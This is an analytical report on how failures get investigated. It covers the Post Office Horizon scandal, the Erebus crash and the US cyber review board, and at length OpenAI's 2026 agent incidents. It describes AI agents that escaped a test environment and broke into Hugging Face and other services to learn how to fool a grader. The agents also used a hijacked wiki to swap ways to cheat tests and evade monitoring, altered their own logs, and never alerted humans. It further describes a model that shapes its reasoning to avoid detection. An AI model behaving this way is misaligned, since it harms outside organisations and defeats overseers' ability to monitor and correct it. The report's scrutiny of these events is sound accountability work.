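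People outside the courts began to expose the problem. In 2009, the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls. Their accounts were good evidence of a problem, but none of the seven could identify the software fault responsible. In 2015, Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that the company's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this was possible. Roll had left Fujitsu in 2004, so his information was old, but it covered the years of many of the prosecutions.

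The Post Office had also commissioned a review. In 2013, the forensic accountants Second Sight reported defects that had affected 76 branches, but said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office publicly stressed that no such evidence had been found. It ended the firm's work in 2015, after disputes over access to documents. In the same month as the 2013 report, a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of that advice until 2020.

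In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case brought by 555 claimants that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. By then the claimants had obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, and had experts who could read it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

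The public inquiry began in 2020 without the power to compel witnesses, which the government granted in June 2021 after many subpostmasters objected. In the first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior people at the Post Office had known, or should have known, that Horizon could produce errors. The judgment had come ten years after the Computer Weekly article, and this finding came sixteen years after it. The courts had the facts wrong for most of that time, so an investigator who treated their early rulings as corroboration of the Post Office's account would have counted the company's claims twice.

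### Erebus and its two official causes

Two official inquiries may name different causes even when they largely agree on what happened. On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight over Antarctica hit Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. In June 1980, the chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, reported that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area of poor visibility when the crew were not certain of their position.

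A royal commission under a judge, Peter Mahon, reached a different conclusion in April 1981. Mahon found that the dominant cause of the disaster was the airline's failure to tell the crew that their route had changed. The airline had corrected the route in its computer hours before the flight. The crew had attended a briefing on a path down the level ice of McMurdo Sound, but the new one led directly over the volcano. In the flat polar light, the white slope looked like more level ice.

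Chippindale also knew about the change of route, so he and Mahon disagreed largely about how much it mattered. Chippindale concentrated on the crew's decisions in the last part of the flight. Mahon asked why an experienced crew had been so confident, and he could question airline staff in public about it. His explanation better accounts for the crew's behaviour, although pilots still argue about whether the captain should have descended. As in the Tempe crash, the agreed facts are more reliable than the choice of a main cause.

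The airline had made Mahon suspicious. After the crash, its chief executive ordered staff to destroy surplus copies of documents about the flight, which he said was to prevent leaks to the press. Mahon accused airline witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies". New Zealand's Court of Appeal and then the Privy Council in London, at that time the country's highest court, ruled that he had treated those witnesses unfairly by not giving them a chance to answer the charge. Neither court overturned his finding on the cause, but for years the airline's defenders could point to the rulings as a reason to doubt the whole report. In 2019 the government, which had owned the airline in 1979, apologised for the airline's actions.

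### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the closest thing the United States has had to an NTSB for software. President Biden created it through an executive order in 2021, with members from government and industry. It completed three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and Microsoft. The last review forced Microsoft to correct its account of the stolen key.

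In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration dismissed all the members of the board and of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory boards, including one on AI safety, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department said it was cutting costs. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks, and never finished. A government can end an investigation this way even if no one disputes the evidence. The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board by law, which would have made it harder to abolish, but Congress did not.

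The executive order remains in force, but the board was still empty in late November 2026. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported the vacancy after a week of serious computer failures at Microsoft, the FAA and elsewhere. Most of the affected organisations were left to investigate themselves. It is unclear whether a working board would have helped. Its charter covered harmful network failures whether or not hackers had caused them, but the board had never reviewed an accidental one.

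The board had serious weaknesses before the dismissals. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, and it could review only cases assigned by the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Members with ties to the technology industry often had to withdraw from cases. In a 2025 letter, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee complained that nothing held members accountable for conflicts of interest.

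The board's ties to CISA also made companies less willing to share information. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) calls those ties perhaps the biggest mistake in the board's design. He led the team that drafted the executive order establishing the board and later served on it. During the Salt Typhoon attacks, companies feared that whatever they told CISA's emergency staff would reach the board, and Greene spent weeks assuring them it would not. He wants a new board outside CISA, with a limited power to compel evidence. He also thinks it should wait until an attack is over, because an inquiry can distract the people trying to stop it.

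Two bills in Congress would create a successor that also covers AI. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent board with subpoena power. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would have five members, no more than three from one party, and would not assign legal fault. The board could investigate near misses as well as actual attacks by AI agents. But its main reviews would cover attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so a case like OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages would probably fall outside them.

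The other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, has sponsors from both parties and would create a board inside CISA. Putting the board there seems likely to repeat the problem Greene describes, unless the law strictly separates investigators from emergency staff. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

### What investigators have to protect

Investigators also have interests, though different ones from leakers or companies. The NTSB can only recommend changes, so its influence depends on people trusting its findings. This gives it a strong reason to check facts and to say little about causes early on. Depending on trust also makes mistakes embarrassing to admit, although parties with new evidence can petition the board to reconsider a finding.

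An agency can also become attached to one way of explaining accidents. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, said that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". This view helps counter the habit of blaming whoever was nearest, which harmed the Erebus pilots and the subpostmasters. But she held this general view before looking at this accident, and an investigator who applied it too rigidly could overlook a person's carelessness. The NTSB doesn't always follow this view. In the Tempe case, the agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

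Investigators may be gentler with companies whose cooperation they will need again. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party to the investigation even after punishing it for talking to reporters about the door plug. That was probably sensible, because nobody else could have explained Boeing's factory records. The Cyber Safety Review Board depended even more on goodwill, since a company could have refused to talk to it.

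Funding limits how thoroughly investigators can examine each accident. The NTSB adopted 1,436 reports in 2025 with a staff of about 400, so most accidents must get far less attention than the Washington collision did. Small failures that could warn of a larger one are likely to get the least attention.

Legal independence does not fully protect an agency from politics either. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, during the Washington investigation. When the board met to decide the cause, only three of its five seats were filled. There is no sign that this changed the findings, which were highly critical of the FAA and the Army, both part of the president's own government.

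## How the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 became public

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire break-in to an autonomous AI agent system, in which AI models plan and take many steps without a person directing them. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

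Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's failure from the outside. It could examine its own servers but not OpenAI's, so its notice could describe what the intruder had done but not where it came from or what it was trying to do. Within those limits the notice was largely accurate, although OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also had something to gain from publishing. It said it had caught the intruder largely with its own AI tools, which might reassure customers.

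### How OpenAI traced the agents to itself

OpenAI took four days to connect its agents to the incident at Hugging Face, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, but saw no connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face told them it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

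OpenAI published a statement the next day. During the test, its agents had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It also admitted deliberately reducing the models' safeguards for the test.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly, but it could hardly have kept it secret. Hugging Face had already gone public and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so it would probably have named the company soon.

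### What OpenAI added over the next five weeks

On 28 July, OpenAI added seven points to its statement. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had contributed to that report, so agreement between the two accounts is not full corroboration.

OpenAI now said that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also said that agents had used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It did not name the services. The update said that OpenAI had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face incident, which had compromised a whole platform. This statement became important in September. On 29 July, OpenAI added that outside advisers, including the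 security company CrowdStrike, were checking its account of the incident.

Insiders filled some of the gaps. At the end of July, Reuters' unnamed sources said that OpenAI's review had turned up more cases of agents getting out of their test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. An unnamed source also identified one of the outside services as Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI then gave a talk about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, on 6 August. (The date comes from a letter by Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat.)

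OpenAI itself named Modal in the technical report of 26 August and explained that the agents had taken over one customer's application. Modal confirmed that they had not breached its platform. Someone who had heard only that Modal was on the list might have concluded that all its customers were at risk.

OpenAI also admitted in the report that it had missed earlier warnings, which was worse news for the company than anything it had published in July.

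| Event | When OpenAI staff noticed | When the public knew, at the latest | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | Around 26 May | 26 August | About 92 |
| Agents showed suspicious activity during a hacking test | 27 June | 26 August | 60 |
| Agents took over an internal software service | 5 July | 26 August | 52 |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |

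The staff who responded to the June alert found that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service crashed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI's July statement described the test environment as "highly isolated", but OpenAI later said that agents had been reaching the internet from its research systems since May.

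OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, the leaders who handled the July crash had not known about the message board or grasped its significance. This claim covers only those leaders. OpenAI did not say whether the team that saw the message board in May had told any other leaders, or why what staff learned in June had not reached the people in charge a week later.

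Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own records. But they embarrass OpenAI, and it had no obvious reason to invent three missed warnings.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters broke the news of a separate incident. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a website for programmers, into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tests and avoid monitoring. Anyone could edit the site, but according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents arrived in May, and a moderator started deleting their pages in June.

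Outside researchers discovered the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. The researchers included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had apparently visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Some of these clues were weak on their own, since anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. Together they were strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company confirmed this a day later by acknowledging what it called the "wiki incident".

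The researchers could show what the agents had posted but had only indirect evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. Reuters relied on a leak for that. Two people said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. The two may have been among the four, so Reuters may have had only four sources.

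Counts of the agents' posts vary. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits and SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts. The researchers' own report gave 18,000 when Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quoted it in *Import AI 472* on 7 September. Two days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote of "nearly 20,000". People may have exaggerated the number as the story spread, but the counts could also differ because the researchers had to rebuild deleted pages and kept updating their report, and because an edit is not necessarily a post. Even the lowest figure supports the main claim.

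### What OpenAI's leaders knew and what they told Congress

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Reuters asked the company what it had known and why it had waited, but got no immediate answer (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

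The wiki's records show that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. Blumenthal wrote that, according to the researchers' evidence, OpenAI knew about the activity by June. That evidence did not come from Reuters' insiders, so it corroborates their claim that people at OpenAI knew before the story appeared.

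In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internal message board, but the leaders who later needed that information did not have it. The leaders may likewise not have known about the agents' use of the wiki. If staff shut the agents down in June but officials only heard about it in August, the researchers and the insiders could both be right.

OpenAI's first response to Reuters also leaves unclear whether the company already knew about the wiki. A spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. Yet the spokesperson also said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI may have said this because it already knew about the wiki, or it may have worked it out the day before publication, when it analysed at least some of the material.

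Some of the leaked claims became stronger as other journalists retold them. Nolan wrote that unnamed employees in the Reuters story said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters reported on 4 September that officials had kept the incident secret and that some people had resisted a wider inquiry, but nobody in that story accused executives of pressuring employees into silence. OpenAI's denial was narrower than it may have sounded. The company told Reuters it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident", but it did not deny that others had resisted or that officials had known about the incident earlier.

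In a letter of 10 August, Casar had asked how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet from training or tests without authorisation. OpenAI replied on 31 August, four days before the Reuters story. It described its work on automatic shutdown but did not hand over the logs that lawmakers had requested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

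Casar complained that a footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The agents used the wiki in those months, so OpenAI may have meant the footnote to cover it. But readers could not have learned from the footnote that agents had taken over somebody else's website. If officials had already known for weeks, as Reuters' sources said, OpenAI left the wiki out of its answer to a question about this kind of event.

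OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when. If the Commission published the date, the public would know that OpenAI had been aware of the incident since at least then.

### How the early claims held up

The table scores the main claims about both incidents by the method used for the Tempe crash.

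| Claim | Source | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI identified the agents as its own | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in; OpenAI's alert concerned an attack on its own systems | Partly right |
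| The agents were focused on finding test solutions | OpenAI, 21 July | This was the main aim, but some agents gathered access for the group | Partly right |
| The agents used accounts on four other services | OpenAI, 28 July | OpenAI described two outside services in its August report | Never settled |
| OpenAI had found nothing else of similar "severity or scale" | OpenAI, 28 July | The wiki incident was less severe but involved a similar number of recorded actions | Partly right |
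| OpenAI had found more escapes from test environments | Reuters' sources, end of July | OpenAI described earlier ones in August | Confirmed |
| Modal was one of the outside services | Unnamed source | OpenAI named Modal in August | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Outside researchers, 4 September | OpenAI acknowledged it the next day | Confirmed |
| OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks | Two Reuters sources, 4 September | OpenAI did not say when it knew | Never settled |
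| Legal advisers and others resisted a wider inquiry | Four Reuters sources, 4 September | OpenAI denied the part about its lawyers | Never settled |

OpenAI's claim about who detected the activity was misleading, though each part of it may be true. The claim came straight after a description of the break-in in the July statement, so most readers would have thought that OpenAI had detected the break-in. The alert came six days after the break-in ended and concerned a different attack. In the statement's next paragraph, OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems.

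In July, OpenAI described the agents' aim as "a rather narrow testing goal". This was mostly right, but the August findings showed stranger behavior. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so they gained nothing by continuing. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials that might be useful to the others. This matters for safety because an agent that gathers access for later use won't necessarily stop when it has its answer.

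Another statement OpenAI made in July was accurate but incomplete. It said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company stressed that this was a distinct model with different final training, and that it did not plan to release that model. Customers waiting for Astra would probably still have wanted to know about the related model's involvement.

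### Whether the wiki incident was comparable

OpenAI has a good defence of its July sentence on severity. The agents gained administrator-level control of some of Hugging Face's servers, whereas DseWiki let anyone edit its pages. The researchers did find attempts to tamper with the wiki itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting research fellow at King's College London, said amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. Even if he is right, the agents did far less to the wiki than to Hugging Face.

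The defence is weaker on scale. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, and the agents made at least 15,000 edits to the wiki over roughly two months. The two incidents involved similar numbers of actions, and the wiki activity lasted much longer, though the counts are not strictly comparable because one step in a break-in can do more damage than thousands of edits. OpenAI had written "severity or scale", so readers could reasonably expect it to mention an incident that was comparable in either respect.

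OpenAI was also describing only what it had identified by 28 July, 38 days before the Reuters story. Reuters' sources said officials had learned of the wiki "weeks ago", which could mean before or after 28 July. If the sentence's writers already knew about the wiki, they chose words that excluded it. If they found out in August, the sentence was honest when they wrote it, but OpenAI then published a long technical report and answered Congress without updating it.

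### Why OpenAI called it misalignment

OpenAI said the wiki incident belonged to a different category. It called the incident misalignment, the industry's word for an AI system behaving in ways its developers did not intend, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had no connection with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

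This argument has some merit. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI called this a long-standing, industry-wide problem in its report. If a company published every instance, the serious ones could be hard to spot. Editing a site that is open to everyone also isn't a break-in in the ordinary sense.

However, OpenAI's technical report weakens the argument about relevance. OpenAI included an episode from 26 May even though it came from "an unrelated research workload". It also included the July attack on its own systems, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, to give "a more complete account". OpenAI also explained that agents had learned during training to leave notes for one another in shared systems, and gave a hypothetical example. The wiki was a real example of agents doing this on somebody else's website. If OpenAI's investigators knew about it by then, they had good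 reason to mention it.

How a company categorises an incident also affects who gets told. Security teams have an established practice of warning the people affected, and in July OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services whose accounts its agents had used. The wiki's moderator, who had spent part of June deleting pages while OpenAI's agents made backups, needed an explanation as much as the owner of a misused account did, whether or not the cause was misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly" into the usual safety and security categories, and in September it promised a framework for disclosing them.

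### The story about Astra

Around 1 September, in the same week as the wiki story, The Information reported non-public details of how OpenAI had built Astra, under the headline *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The story was relevant to how well anyone could investigate future incidents, though it was not about an incident itself. Outsiders had worked out much of what happened at Hugging Face by reading the agents' written reasoning.

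The Information reported that Astra used a method called recurrent depth, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). The model runs its data through the same part of the network several times before it writes anything. This saves computing power, but some of the reasoning never appears as text that a person or a monitoring program could read.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but Gizmodo noted that he did not deny that Astra used the technique. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the technique's use so that the model's reasoning stayed readable. In effect, they confirmed the leaked fact and disputed how worrying it was. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Other experts worried less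 about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

OpenAI's documentation soon supported part of the concern. When the company launched Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra's written reasoning was often shorter and left out evidence that a monitor would need, according to OpenAI's model card, as quoted by The Stack. When told about monitoring, the model could also adjust its reasoning to make detection less likely.

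Neither the leak nor the model card showed that recurrent depth had caused the decline. Pachocki thought monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to the model's architecture. Tomek Korbak, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the company was still investigating the cause. The Information was right about the technique, and OpenAI confirmed that the model had become harder to monitor, but it was never settled whether the technique was the reason. The leak gave outside experts only about two days' notice before the launch, and it was useful mainly because they learned from it which design choice to ask about.

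### From six incidents to tens of thousands

Outsiders had found at least 12 more websites by 9 September, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). A day later, a group of volunteers counted at least 14 sites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These finds are less certain than the discovery of DseWiki because most consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki.

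On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they were the first OpenAI had published under its new framework. The disclosure supported what an OpenAI employee had told Time magazine, in a remark Blumenthal quoted in his letter. The employee said that the Hugging Face break-in looked like a warning shot to outsiders, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

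Ten days later, Axios published a much larger number, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, quoted a line from the article calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known", which is too vague to score.

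The number is more specific, but it means little without a definition of an incident. The edits to DseWiki, for example, could count as one incident or as more than 15,000. Tens of thousands would be an extraordinary total if each such episode counted only once. OpenAI had also said in August that it was using AI to search millions of past model runs for misbehaviour. As an illustration, a search of two million runs that flagged 1% of them would produce 20,000 cases to review, many of which might turn out to be minor or false alarms. The companies may well have been reviewing tens of thousands of cases without having found that many serious failures.

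On 1 October, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In July, OpenAI had mentioned four accounts on four services, and a few more in other tests. The new figure shows that the agents had reached far more outsiders than OpenAI's early statements suggested. It doesn't confirm Axios's number, since one organisation could have been involved in a single incident or in hundreds.

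## What outside investigators of AI models could and could not establish

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and three outsiders published their own account the same day. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI had let them read the agents' messages and written reasoning. They learned a great deal in a few days, but only about the questions and dates that OpenAI had agreed to.

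### What OpenAI allowed

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' terms in unusual detail. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days in its offices. The company then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence.

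OpenAI limited the review to 26 June through 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator control of an internal service that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face also reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, so the end date fits the break-in there. But agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for several more days, which the review could not cover.

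Six of the investigators' seven questions concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had concealed anything or worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, which they did not see before publication, so the two reports do not fully corroborate each other.

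OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private draft quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

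METR had accepted similar limits before. In a review of OpenAI's safety tests for one of its open-weight models, METR (2025) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

### What the review added

OpenAI did not say in its July statement how many agents took part. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers could already use.

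The investigators also changed the explanation of the agents' motive from stealing the test's answers to learning how to fool the grader. A company that believed the first explanation might have stored its answers somewhere safer, which would have done little to stop these agents.

The evidence for the new explanation is good but not precise. An AI model sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled about 60% of them as mainly trying to learn about the grader, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The percentages could easily change if a person read the same transcripts.

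The investigators were more certain that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of those already active on the message board joined it. An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

### How more data changed the picture

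On their first visit, the investigators worked with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end, they had about 285. They asked for a broader set on 3 August and offered to continue without it if they could state the gap clearly. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble.

The investigators then tested how complete the set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and gathered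 1,196 transcripts.

With the larger set, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message only about 4% of the time. The investigators' conclusion that the agents in this set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages is therefore reasonable, provided the AI tools traced them correctly. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they held a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

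The extra visits also led to one of the most worrying findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had altered the records of some of their own actions. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this. If the three had published after the two days they planned, their report would have left out the tampering and relied on a minority of the evidence.

### Why evidence from AI agents is hard to use

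The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators used AI tools for most of the reading, and the tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One tool overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expect they missed others. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

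The tools ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had written an innocuous description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the tool's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second tool that reviewed the case suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that the tools were lying but said they might not have noticed. Using a model from another company would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its prototype's reasoning to a competitor.

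Relying on AI tools also made the investigators more dependent on OpenAI. The company let them process ten times as much text per minute on the last visit as on the first, and gave them a version of the model without the safety filters that had been interfering with their analysis. A company could hinder a review by withholding this sort of help, even if it hid no documents.

Investigators also have to consider whether the system under investigation has changed the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of altered records in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These alterations were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated grader rather than people. More skilful alterations would be harder to find, so 7% is better read as a minimum. The investigators thought they would also have seen some moderately skilful attempts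 if agents had hidden other alterations completely. That is a sensible argument, but it doesn't prove that there were no hidden alterations.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to delete or edit messages, which they had a reason to do. The investigators found no successful deletions, but they had no transcripts from the days when agents had the most control. The best protection is a second record that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's logs provided one for activity on its own servers.

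Finally, investigators may have to reproduce a behaviour to explain it. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, whose developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted route. The investigators thought this had pushed agents towards cheating. One could test this by giving the same model only solvable tasks and counting how often it still cheated, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. An OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they helped one another so readily, but that question was outside the investigation's scope.

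### Whether the review was independent

Critics objected to the terms more than to the findings. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that the terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible, Nolan reported. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage had already been destroyed and investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

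Wildeford's comparison is partly fair. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal service that agents had been misusing, which by its own account erased the messages they had left there. The repair was sensible and came before the break-in, but it removed evidence from the period under review. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. However, OpenAI said it had encrypted the prototype rather than destroying it, and it tripled the planned time on site. Far more transcripts also survived than the comparison suggests.

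David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, was more concerned about incentives. He told Fortune that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that METR had to weigh tough scrutiny against the risk of losing that access. OpenAI could decline to invite METR back, whereas the NTSB can expel a company from an investigation. Krueger wanted dozens of investigators with no relationship to the company, and as much time and access as they needed.

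The investigators largely concede the point about incentives. They wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions. Disclosing this was honest, but it makes the report harder to interpret, because readers cannot compare the private draft with the final text to see what was softened.

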